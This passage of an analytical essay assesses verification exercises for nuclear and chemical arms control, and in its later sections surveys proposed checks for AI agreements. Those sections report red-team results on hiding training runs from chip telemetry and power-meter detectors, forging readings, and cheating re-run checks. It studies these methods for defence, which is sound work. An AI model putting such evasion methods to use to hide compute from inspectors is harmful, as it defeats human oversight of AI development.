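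The organisers had understandable reasons for keeping control. Nobody would want players to smuggle real plutonium past the guards at a working weapons plant for an exercise, and an unpredictable host could disrupt a timetable that 250 people depend on. These reasons apply much less to Menzingen, where the hosts could safely have chosen which containers to fill, added some lead shielding and carried a weak radioactive source around in a bag while the inspectors measured the background.

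In a test-ban inspection, the host's legal rights offer an even better opportunity. The treaty allows an inspected country to protect its secrets by declaring a total of up to 50 square kilometres off limits. In Namibia that would have been about 6 per cent of the search area, but a guilty country would know where the evidence was and could place it off limits. An exercise could test this by telling the host team where the evidence was and letting it draw the boundaries.

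## How far exercise results carry over to real inspections

Even an exercise with a cunning and well-funded host team would not show what share of real violations inspectors would catch. Everyone knows it is an exercise, and this affects how hard the inspectors look, how the host cheats and how readily either side accuses the other. Some of these effects raise the measured detection rate relative to real inspections, and others lower it.

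### What changes when the inspection is real

Inspectors in an exercise usually expect cheating. The 26 officers sent to Texas to inspect 72 bombs, for example, had good reason to suspect that some were fake. Detection rates from exercises are therefore too high to apply to routine inspections, such as repeated visits to a chemical plant, where there is probably no cheating and inspectors don't expect any. This matters much less for a challenge inspection, because somebody already suspects the site.

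The cheater in an exercise follows the organisers' rules and has perhaps a few weeks and a small budget, whereas a government could spend years on a disguise and test it on its own instruments first. This difference also makes the measured detection rate too high, and is probably the largest of the errors. But a real cheater has to keep a secret for years among hundreds of people. A two-week exercise gives the inspectors no defectors or suspicious purchase orders, so in that respect the measured rate is too low.

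In most of the American tests, both sides worked for the same government. The inspectors spoke the host's language and knew how its paperwork should look, an advantage over foreign inspectors that makes the detection rate too high. The evaders' knowledge of the inspectors' equipment and methods has the opposite effect. The inspectors' advantage probably has the larger effect, since most treaties let a host examine the equipment beforehand, so real evaders could also learn about it.

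A wrong accusation in an exercise has no consequences beyond some embarrassment at the debriefing. Inspectors can therefore accuse on thinner evidence than they would dare to use against a real government, which inflates both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The 1967 bomb test partly corrected for this by requiring inspectors to give evidence whenever they called an item fake.

Real inspectorates can be very reluctant to accuse anyone. The IAEA has the right to demand a special inspection if it has doubts about a country, but Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, argued that it had in effect lost this right by hardly using it in about 50 years. Kelley, who inspected nuclear sites in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, knew of only two minor exceptions, in Romania and North Korea, and thought the IAEA feared the crisis that a demand might cause. Under the Chemical Weapons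 Convention, member states have let inspected plants copy the inspectors' notebooks. Thränert and Tucker (2007), in *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons*, worried that this would make inspectors less willing to report violations.

### When almost everyone is honest

The rarity of real cheating makes alarms less trustworthy, and the 1967 test gives an idea of how much. Its best field results were a 62 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false alarm rate. Suppose that inspectors with those rates examine 10,000 weapons under a treaty, and that one in 100 is fake:

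1. There are 100 fakes and 9,900 real weapons.
2. The inspectors catch 62 per cent of the fakes, which is 62.
3. They wrongly call 5 per cent of the real weapons fake, which is 495.
4. They therefore raise 557 alarms, of which 62 are right, or about 11 per cent.

In the test itself, where fakes were common, about 91 per cent were right.

The 11 per cent figure is very uncertain because the false alarm rate behind it seems to rest on two mistakes in 40 judgements. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 17 per cent. About half of the alarms would be right at the low end of that range, but fewer than one in 25 at the high end. Uncertainty about the detection rate affects the figure far less. An exercise with few honest items is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust an alarm.

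A second inspection makes the alarms more reliable. If another team with the same skill re-examined all 557 suspect objects, it would again flag about 38 fakes and 25 real weapons. About 61 per cent of these confirmed alarms would be right, though the two teams together would catch only 38 per cent of the fakes. The calculation assumes that the teams make unrelated mistakes, but if an odd feature of a real weapon misled the first team, it would probably mislead the second as well.

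Scattering the fakes evenly among the countries is also unrealistic, because a country that cheats will probably have many fakes and most countries will have none. At the same rates, a country presenting 50 real weapons would set off two or three alarms on average, while one presenting 25 real weapons and 25 fakes would set off about 17. So a government should doubt a single alarm but take a cluster very seriously, unless the alarms could share an innocent cause. At Menzingen, for instance, neutrons leaking from the next bunker could have set off an alarm at every container in the room.

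### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

The calculation above assumes that inspectors look equally carefully whether fakes are common or rare. Psychologists have tested this assumption, and it is probably wrong.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, similar to X-ray images of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. They missed 16 per cent when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

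In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found the same effect but doubted that the volunteers had failed to see the targets. When they let people change their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Apparently people had got used to pressing "no" and realised their mistake a moment too late. In *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (2009), Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe tried this with harder pictures, more like real luggage, and found that letting people correct their answers no longer solved the problem.

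Experts can also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months, so that cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When some of them later read the same cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent. Either the higher share of cancers in the laboratory or the radiologists' knowledge that they were in a study could have caused the difference. Trial inspections differ from real ones in the same two ways, which makes this the most relevant of the experiments. However, an earlier study by Gur and colleagues, *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (2003), varied the share of abnormal chest X-rays between 2 and 28 per cent and found no significant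 effect on radiologists' accuracy.

The effect has been hard to remove. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to make people more willing to report a target, and most failed. A short burst of practice with many targets and immediate feedback worked, and people stayed more willing to do so for a while afterward. Airports use a related method, projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

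The same paper found that rarity made people more reluctant to report a target, rather than worse at telling targets from other objects, so false alarms fell along with detections. If treaty inspectors behave the same way, they will miss more cheats than an exercise suggests, but their alarms will be somewhat more reliable than the 11 per cent calculation implies.

Any estimate of how large the effect would be for weapons inspectors is a guess. The volunteers looked at each picture for a few seconds, while the officers in Texas spent 16 to 26 minutes on each object in their first two batches. An inspector with a checklist can't give up as easily as the volunteers could. The volunteers' task is probably closest to watching surveillance footage or checking hundreds of seals.

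### Testing inspectors who do not know it

Governments can avoid some of these problems by testing their own inspectors covertly. The best-known results come from American airports. In *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (2015), ABC News reported that the Department of Homeland Security's undercover testers got fake weapons or explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the screener who did the pat-down missed a fake bomb taped to the tester's back.

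The 96 per cent miss rate comes from testers who knew how checkpoints worked and chose their tricks accordingly, as a competent terrorist might. It does not apply to all weapons. Screeners find thousands of guns a year, mostly in the bags of passengers who say they forgot about them.

The department removed the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints. TSA retrained its officers and sent fewer unvetted passengers through its faster lanes, which contributed to very long queues the following spring. In 2017, *TSA Fails Most Tests in Latest Undercover Operation at US Airports*, an ABC News report, put the failure rate in another round of tests at around 80 per cent. That seems to be the latest overall figure made public, because the government classifies the results. Screeners may have improved, but outsiders cannot tell, because they don't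 know whether the testers' tricks were equally difficult both times.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has run covert tests that are closer to arms control. In *Border Security* (2006), it described how its investigators had driven radioactive material into the United States across the Canadian and Mexican borders. The radiation detectors sounded the alarm both times, but officers accepted the investigators' forged documents and let them through. An exercise designed to test only the detectors would have counted both crossings as successes.

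A year later, GAO reported that it had invented a company and obtained a licence for radioactive material from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 28 days. Its investigators then altered the licence so they could order much more material than it allowed. The commission tightened its checks and began visiting applicants. When GAO tried again with three invented companies, described in *Nuclear Security* (2016), two failed to get a licence and one succeeded. Three attempts are far too few for a useful failure rate, but the repeat test showed that the reform had stopped some fraudulent applications but not all.

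A staged exercise rarely tests this whole chain, from the instrument to the tired official who decides how to respond to its alarm. Covert tests do when they stay secret, but in 2006 TSA emailed airport security staff to warn them that testers were about and describe what they looked like.

### What Iraq hid

The inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War offer the best real comparison, since the government was determined to cheat and much of the truth later came out. UNSCOM, a United Nations commission, covered chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and an IAEA team covered the nuclear programme. Both could demand to go anywhere and question anyone, far stronger rights than inspectors have under an ordinary treaty.

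The rehearsals at chemical plants had begun with a broadly true declaration, but Iraq's nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and, according to Kelley, covered only activities the IAEA had been inspecting before the war. Inspectors soon discovered many secret facilities and tonnes of undeclared nuclear material. A fertiliser plant at Al Qaim had been producing refined uranium ore. The United States knew about it and bombed it on the third night of the air war, but the IAEA was unaware of it.

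Inspectors in Iraq got from intelligence much of the information that a declaration provides in a rehearsal. Western officials briefed them in Bahrain before they entered the country, and gave some American and British inspectors detailed instructions on what to look for and where. In September 1991, guided by American intelligence, a team raided two office buildings before dawn and had to decide quickly which of thousands of pages, many in Arabic, were worth taking. The Iraqis took back what the team had seized at the first building, and a stand-off at the second lasted several days. The team still got out two progress reports on the bomb programme, which guided inspectors for years. People had learned from trials in the 1980s how to do a mass balance and cover secret equipment, but not how to find the right documents quickly while the host tried to stop them.

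Inspectors also needed skills nobody had planned for. They brought in an American dam engineer to decide whether a huge construction site near Mosul was a cover for nuclear work, and French military divers to search the Tigris for the cooling pipes of a rumoured secret reactor. Neither check found anything suspicious.

Graham Pearson, a specialist in biological arms control, recalled in UNIDIR's journal that UNSCOM's planners expected to finish within six months or a year. Kelley remembered people presuming it might take only 90 days. Inspections of various kinds continued until 2003. The nuclear inspectors feared that their mission would end early, so they destroyed equipment before they had properly studied it, and never learned how far Iraq's designs for uranium centrifuges had developed. The chief inspectors also changed often, and Iraq used this to withhold information.

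The inspectors were slowest to uncover Iraq's biological weapons. Iraq destroyed buildings at the Salman Pak site shortly before they first visited in August 1991. UNSCOM doubted Iraq's account but was short of staff, and for three years it gave priority to destroying chemical weapons. When it returned to biological weapons, it found that Iraq had bought 39 tons of growth media, the food on which bacteria are grown. UNSCOM could ask where it had all gone, because growth media does not multiply as bacteria do.

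Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had run a biological weapons programme, but still denied filling any weapons. The following month General Hussein Kamel Hassan, who according to the Iraqi government had ordered the concealment, left for Jordan. Iraq then withdrew its latest declaration and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. It also directed UNSCOM's chairman to a farm where more than half a million pages of weapons documents were locked in a chicken coop.

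It's unclear how an exercise would score this case. Inspectors missed the programme in 1991, had clear evidence of it by early 1995, and learned how large it was only after a senior official fled. A detection rate needs a time limit, and most exercises set it at a few days. A limit that short may underestimate what a slow, patient inspectorate can find, although in four years a country could do a lot of damage with weapons inspectors hadn't yet found.

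Iraq cheated in three ways that earlier tests and studies had warned about, and none of those warnings depended on a measured detection rate. Iraq hid weapons while disarmament was getting under way, as Melman had thought a cheat should. It moved chemical production equipment out of UNSCOM's sight, much as the British had feared a depot might move its ammunition. For years it also gave UNSCOM declarations that it later admitted were deliberately misleading, similar to the false accounts that had worried France.

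Real inspections also end differently from exercises, because there is no control team to announce the answer. In *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, Forden (2022), of the American weapons laboratory Sandia, argued that governments decide whether a country has disarmed mainly by judging whether its leaders have chosen to. The United Nations lifted its sanctions on South Africa in October 1993, for example, but inspectors did not measure the last drum of low-enriched uranium there until 2011. Forden thought this was reasonable, since inspectors will never explain every gap and need only show that the remaining gaps don't matter. An exercise that marks separate calls of "real" or "fake" does not test this judgement. Governments may also ignore a correct judgement. According to Kelley, the IAEA had thoroughly documented by 2003 that Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme, but the invasion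 still went ahead.

### The inspection nobody has asked for

No country appears to have requested a real challenge inspection since the trials of the late 1980s. The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed in its July 2025 *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* that no member had requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. Nor had any member used the convention's separate procedure for investigating an alleged attack. The OPCW instead sent special missions to Syria and other countries under improvised arrangements.

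Sudan may be the most likely place for a first attempt at a challenge inspection. In October 2025, after reports that Sudan's army had used chlorine as a weapon, Human Rights Watch (2025) urged all members of the convention to support an investigation that included a challenge inspection. The following September, the OPCW told The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, that several countries had formally asked Sudan for clarification, a milder step that the convention provides for under the same article as challenge inspections. On 23 November 2026, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik, the OPCW's director-general was still referring to requests for clarification. Matiashe (2026) reported in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* that the OPCW's Executive Council was still examining the allegations a week later. None of these three 2026 reports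 mentioned a request for a challenge inspection.

Fear for military and commercial secrets only partly explains why members avoid challenge inspections. Thränert and Tucker thought that numerous trials had shown how a host could protect its secrets, yet members had come to see challenge inspection as too politically dangerous to use. A rehearsal cannot reveal this kind of obstacle, because its organisers have already decided that the inspection will take place. A high detection rate at suspected sites is of little use if governments almost never ask for an inspection.

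Inspectors on a real challenge inspection might also be held up on arrival. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not named the points of entry that inspectors should use, and 107 had not provided a record of the radio frequencies inspectors could use. Another 20 had given the OPCW no usable information about visas. The national trials of the 1980s didn't test visa arrangements, because officials were inspecting factories in their own country. The OPCW continues to hold exercises, such as one in Slovakia in May 2025 in which 13 inspectors worked through complex scenarios with real chemical agents. But inspectors have to leave after seven years unless the OPCW rehires them, so it loses some of those who have practised most.

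Inspectors who depend on a country's own declarations can miss weapons it doesn't declare, as happened in Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, most observers thought the programme was gone by 2016. The OPCW (2026) reported that inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. But Syria had kept other weapons, and later investigations found that it had used chemical weapons several times since 2014.

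The OPCW's staff had said for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they couldn't prove how much was missing until the government changed. The new government promised in 2025 to cooperate, and in May 2026 a team visiting undeclared sites found dozens of chemical munitions, including bombs and rockets (AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). The following month Syria added missing sites and munitions to its declaration, though 19 of the 26 issues that the staff had raised were still open, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group.

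### False confidence or useful faults

There is a good case that exercises create false confidence. The early optimism at Exercise First Look and the inspectors' high confidence in Norway both went well beyond what anyone had tested. Officials may remember that a trial went well but forget that the host was friendly. A precise-looking detection rate could mislead them even more than a vague report of success.

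But exercises have exposed many faults, and these carry over to real inspections much better than the rates do. If laboratory staff with little practice can falsify a uranium measurement in front of inspectors, a government with years to prepare can do it too. A bad result is therefore usually more informative than a good one, which may only mean that the evasion team was weak. Some faults come from the exercise itself. Torland had too few escorts in 2009, for example, which a real weapons plant could solve by assigning more staff. But it is usually easy to tell whether a real host would have the same problem.

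Comparisons between procedures carry over in part. The absolute rates from the 1967 test would not apply to Soviet weapons, but inspectors who could look through an open door would very probably still do better than those who could not. An adversary who knew the door would be open would build a better fake, though, so the advantage would shrink.

Finding a fault is also useful only if someone fixes it. In 2015, TSA set up a process to address weaknesses it found in its covert tests. GAO reported in *Aviation Security* (2019) that by September 2018, TSA had put nine of these weaknesses through the process and formally resolved none.

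## What has been tested so far for AI agreements

No treaty limits AI development yet, but researchers have begun to build instruments that inspectors might use to enforce one, and a few have tried to fool these instruments. The adversarial tests published so far date from 2026, and nearly all rely on electricity use and other physical signs of a chip at work. For the other main checks, researchers have mostly produced designs and demonstrations rather than adversarial tests.

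### What states might have to declare

Companies train AI models, often on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They then run the finished model on similar chips to answer users' requests, which is called inference. An agreement might require a state to declare how many AI chips it has, which data centres hold them, which large training runs it plans, and what work each cluster (a group of linked chips) does.

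One possible threshold comes from a US executive order that, until January 2025, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A single Nvidia A100, a chip introduced in 2020, would need about 10,000 years at full speed to perform that many. A secret run of that size would therefore take thousands of chips, which is the main reason to think inspectors might find it.

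*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban large training runs but let existing services such as ChatGPT continue, so inspectors would have to tell training from inference on the same chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed in July 2026 that the United States and China trace their chips and move them to licensed data centres, where each side could send auditors. The group estimated that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If there were ten million chips, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be 150,000, enough to fill a very large data centre.

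By September 2026, worries about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi (Atlantic Council, *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI*, 2026). Prominent figures in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter rules. The two governments held their first AI talks that month (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). They then announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 11 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The announced terms do not include inspections or limits on training.

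Distrust is a large part of the difficulty. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) quoted him in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* to explain why they were working on verification.

### Counting and locating chips

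In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed verifying compliance with rules on large training runs by monitoring computing power, partly with chips that would log their activity for inspectors to analyse later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described six overlapping layers of verification, including functions built into chips, sensors outside the chips, monitors on network cables, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), thought some AI agreements could work but expected checks on AI in weapons and other mobile devices to face severe political obstacles.

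The simplest check is to count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advised governments to track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, which they thought would be hard to find. Inspectors could compare serial numbers with a declared list and put seals on the servers. If a host had removed or swapped 1 per cent of the 100,000 chips in a building, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one discrepancy. This check would not detect chips that the host had never declared.

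It is unclear whether anyone has tested chip counts or seals against a data centre operator who is trying to cheat. Seals caused trouble in the Norwegian warhead exercise, and they probably would in data centres too, because staff need to open servers to replace broken parts.

Satellite images can help check a declaration. In FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts studied one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, and found that the companies' announcements did not always match the activity on the ground. Both sites were publicly known, so the study does not show whether analysts would find a hidden one.

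A location check is meant to show that a chip is where its owner says it is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a method in which servers at known locations send the chip a challenge and time its reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away. Slowing the reply only makes the chip look more distant. The host might try to have a different machine answer, so each chip needs its own secret key.

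American lawmakers are already considering such checks to stop chip smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill in March 2026 that would require them for exported AI chips, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). There appears to be no published adversarial test of the timing method. Tests on chips whose owners aren't cheating would measure its accuracy, but not how hard it is to steal a key.

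### Five rounds of disguise

Nvidia's chips already report readings such as power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a program to recognise training from nine of these readings, sampled once a second. They then tried to fool it over five rounds. They tested nine chip models and recorded about 117 chip-hours of work, including 421 runs of disguised training.

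In each round they invented new disguises, tried them on the existing detector and then retrained it. The table gives a range of detection rates because some disguises worked better than others. For the last column, the detector had been trained on other disguises but not on the one being tested.

| Round | Class of disguise | Caught by the previous detector | Caught after practice on other disguises |
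|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Varying how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training look like inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combining disguises on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading the work over several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the detector | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The detector caught every example of the disguises it had been trained on, which suggests that inspectors would gain a lot from collecting and sharing tricks. But a government that invented a new disguise would keep it secret, so the last column better reflects what inspectors would face. Its lowest figures matter most because a cheat would choose the disguise that worked best.

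In the fifth round, the evaders could study the detector's inner workings, and their best disguise hid training from it up to 94 per cent of the time. Rahman and Tajdari compared this access to a disaster in which a developer steals the detector from the inspectors. Such access might be normal under a treaty, since hosts usually insist on examining inspection equipment.

The multi-chip results are the most encouraging, because large training runs need many chips, and those chips have to exchange data in recognisable patterns. But the largest machines in the test had only eight chips. The same project also built the detector and the disguises, and an outside team with a reward for winning might have found better disguises.

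False alarms could be a serious problem. In the baseline test, the detector wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of non-training work as training, though it did better in some other tests. If that rate applied to every 30 seconds of operation, a single honest chip would set off about 88 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to look for alarms that persisted, but a legitimate program that resembled training could produce those too.

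All of these figures also hold only if the host cannot forge the readings. A host that controls the software could report false ones, and the protected hardware that would prevent this does not exist yet. The laboratory cheating in the 1967 bomb test shows the risk of relying on a host's own measurements.

### Measuring power from outside

If inspectors could measure an AI chip's power use themselves, they would not need to trust the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of honest work, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new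 to it. Training stood out mainly because power drops briefly when the computer updates the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

The researchers then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises: breaking up the weight update, slowing the chip, mixing in decoy inference, and combining decoys with a lighter form of training that changes few weights. After being trained on the other disguises, the detector caught at least 99 per cent of each of the first three. It caught only 48 to 88 per cent of the fourth.

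Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that checks for the brief drop in power, which raised that figure to at least 98 per cent. They set the rule's threshold so that it flagged none of their honest recordings. However, they designed the rule to catch a disguise they already knew about, so the result shows that they fixed a known fault, but not how well the detector would do against an evasion team that knew about the rule.

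The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a 100-day run would take about 139 to 326 days. That would give inspectors more time to notice the run, and might make cheating pointless in a close race.

The test was easier than a real inspection in one respect, because each recording of training contained at least one complete weight update. Five seconds of a real training run might not contain one, although inspectors could watch for longer.

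Other researchers have used similar physical measurements to recover the design and even the weights of AI models, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cited this work but did not report how much their own probe would reveal. They found that their detector worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings. An exercise could compare access levels by varying the number of readings, as ACDA compared them with bombs, if someone also measured how much less an inspector could steal at the lower rate.

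### A meter for the whole data centre

Putting a probe on every chip would be a lot of work, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for training in the power supply of a whole facility (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. The rhythm drifts as parts overheat or slow down, so the researchers tracked it with a method that sonar operators use to follow a tone that changes pitch.

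The researchers had no data from a real facility, so they tested the method on simulated power records. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate. They then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm of training. The most effective hid training in up to 73 per cent of the observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs disguised this way, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run.

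A day contains 288 five-minute observations. If the method flagged 27 per cent of them at a cheating site, it would raise about 78 alarms there, compared with about three at an honest site. If the observations were independent, almost no cheat would escape detection. But up to 13 per cent did, which suggests that some runs were hard to detect all day. A run that escaped one day might therefore escape the next.

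Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, inspectors who ran one such test a day at each of 50 honest sites would raise about 18 false alarms a year. The researchers warned that other work with a similar rhythm could also set off the alarm. Simulated power records can't show how often that would happen in real data centres.

Hiding the rhythm this way made training less effective, though it did not slow the chips. In small trials, an operator needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to train an equally good model.

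### How much work a meter can miss

Detecting a training run is easier than accounting for all the work a chip does. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers worked out how much undeclared computation a chip could do without making its total electricity use look suspicious. They assumed that inspectors had a perfect meter, knew how much declared work the chip had done, and had checked which number format it used.

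The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation varies. On an A100, the declared operations cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each. Inspectors have to accept any total that honest work could produce, so a host whose declared work is cheap has energy to spare. The worst case goes like this:

1. Declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity.
2. Each declared operation leaves up to 1.09 picojoules unexplained, and the cheapest hidden operation costs 0.51. There is room for about 2.14 hidden operations for each declared one, or 90 per cent of capacity.
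3. Uncertainty about how much power the chip uses when idle makes room for another 26 per cent.
4. The hidden work could therefore reach 116 per cent of capacity.

The total can exceed 100 per cent because the researchers measured capacity in declared operations, and some simpler operations run twice as fast. The chip has 58 per cent of its time left, which is exactly enough for that much hidden work.

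A real host may not be able to reach all these limits at once. The researchers ran pairs of honest and cheating jobs that drew the same total energy, so all the cheating jobs would have passed the inspectors' energy test. The cheating jobs hid work equal to 19 to 41 per cent of capacity. The most a host could hide on this chip is therefore between 41 and 116 per cent of capacity.

If inspectors also re-ran the declared work on their own chips, the limit would fall from 116 to 34 per cent. It would fall to about 6 per cent if they could also assume that the hidden work was of a realistic type and that the chip was never cold. Both reductions depend on knowing the chip's clock speed, which inspectors cannot currently observe reliably. Without it, re-running the work would leave the limit near 100 per cent. Inspectors also cannot check the assumption about realistic work, which is a guess about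 the cheat's plans.

If the 6 per cent figure held for a data centre with 100,000 chips, a host could still hide the work of about 6,000 of them. The researchers measured single chips and did not claim that the figure would hold at that scale.

The two studies suggest that power meters could be good at detecting large, synchronised training runs but poor at accounting for every operation. Even detecting training runs may become less useful. Ansari (2026) warned in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the difference between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary as developers get more out of inference and light retraining. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model learns from its own graded answers, and producing those answers is inference.

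### Recording what enters and leaves

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Inspectors could use taps to learn what a cluster is doing, but a company would not let them read its customers' messages or its models. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that gives inspectors only hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. It is practically impossible to alter a piece of data without changing its hash.

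The host keeps the data. Inspectors later pick some hashes at random and ask the host to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check it without showing it to the inspectors. If the host has misreported one record in 1,000, a check of 3,200 random records has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. If it has misreported only one in 10,000, the chance falls to 27 per cent.

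The device also rewrites some of the labels on ordinary messages and evens out their timing, to stop the host from smuggling results out in either. Passive splitters let the host see everything that goes to the inspectors, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. This addresses the kind of equipment dispute that arose at Burghfield in 2011.

The tap is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues thought a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, pointed out in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) that taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication. One forgotten cable or hidden radio could defeat the system, so inspectors would also have to search the building. ACDA was planning an attack on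 a tamper-resistant data link in 1968, but no published attack on a tap for AI agreements has been found.

A cruder alternative in the draft treaty is to limit how fast chips can send data to one another. Training on many chips needs much more of this traffic than most inference does, so a strict limit could make large training runs impractical without anyone reading the data. A test would have to measure how much the limit slowed legitimate services and check whether developers could adapt their training to it.

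### Running declared work again

If a host declares that a cluster used a certain model to answer certain requests, inspectors could rerun a sample of those requests on chips they trust and compare the answers. Small rounding differences between chips have complicated this, because a host could blame a mismatch on rounding or use the differences to hide messages.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to prevent a host from explaining a mismatch as noise. The researchers fixed the conditions of the calculation and predicted the exact outputs of language models on four types of Nvidia chip. The check would then become pass or fail. This demonstration on inference shows that exact comparison can work, but not that a cheat would fail.

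Researchers have described ways for a host to pass some weaker checks without doing what the checks are meant to verify. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that, under some methods, a dishonest host could write any text it liked and calculate matching evidence afterwards. Kimpson and colleagues cited a 2026 attack on another approach, in which the host supplies a mathematical proof that it did the calculation. A "hollow" model could pass that test with little computation.

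Re-running declared work also cannot reveal work that the host did not declare, so inspectors have to combine it with taps, power meters or some other evidence that the declaration is complete.

Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot system with network taps and re-running on a rack of H200 chips (Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*). In its own progress report, Amodo said that adversarial testing of re-running had not started and that the security of the computers that would do the re-running was not on track (Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*).

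### A demonstration and a planned attack

Some checks have worked between willing partners. OpenMined, a non-profit, held a demonstration with the AI company Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, showing that several parties could inspect the code that would carry out a check. A Lawfare article argued that such code could be better than a human inspector, because both sides can confirm that it doesn't remember or transmit anything it shouldn't. Britain and Norway hoped to confirm the same about their information barrier, but found this very hard to do. The Lawfare article mentions no attempt to cheat.

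Lucid Computing, which builds verification equipment, has announced the most ambitious adversarial test so far. It plans to install its system on two servers with eight H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute that will keep using them for ordinary work. The system will check claims about where the chips are, what work they do and which model they are running. Over 18 months, a red team under the institute's authority will try to forge readings, tamper with equipment and smuggle data out.

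Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the partners promise to publish failures as well as successes. That is a clear improvement on tests in which one team plays both sides. But the announced targets include no overall detection rate or false alarm rate. One target is to fix every serious weakness the red team finds, which would be easy to meet if the red team found few. Lucid says that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster and that its system is not ready for a treaty.

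The evasion teams may also need help from AI, because a state that wanted to cheat on an AI agreement would probably have highly capable AI systems. Scher and Thiergart warned that it may be very difficult to build checks that can resist such systems.

### No published practice inspection

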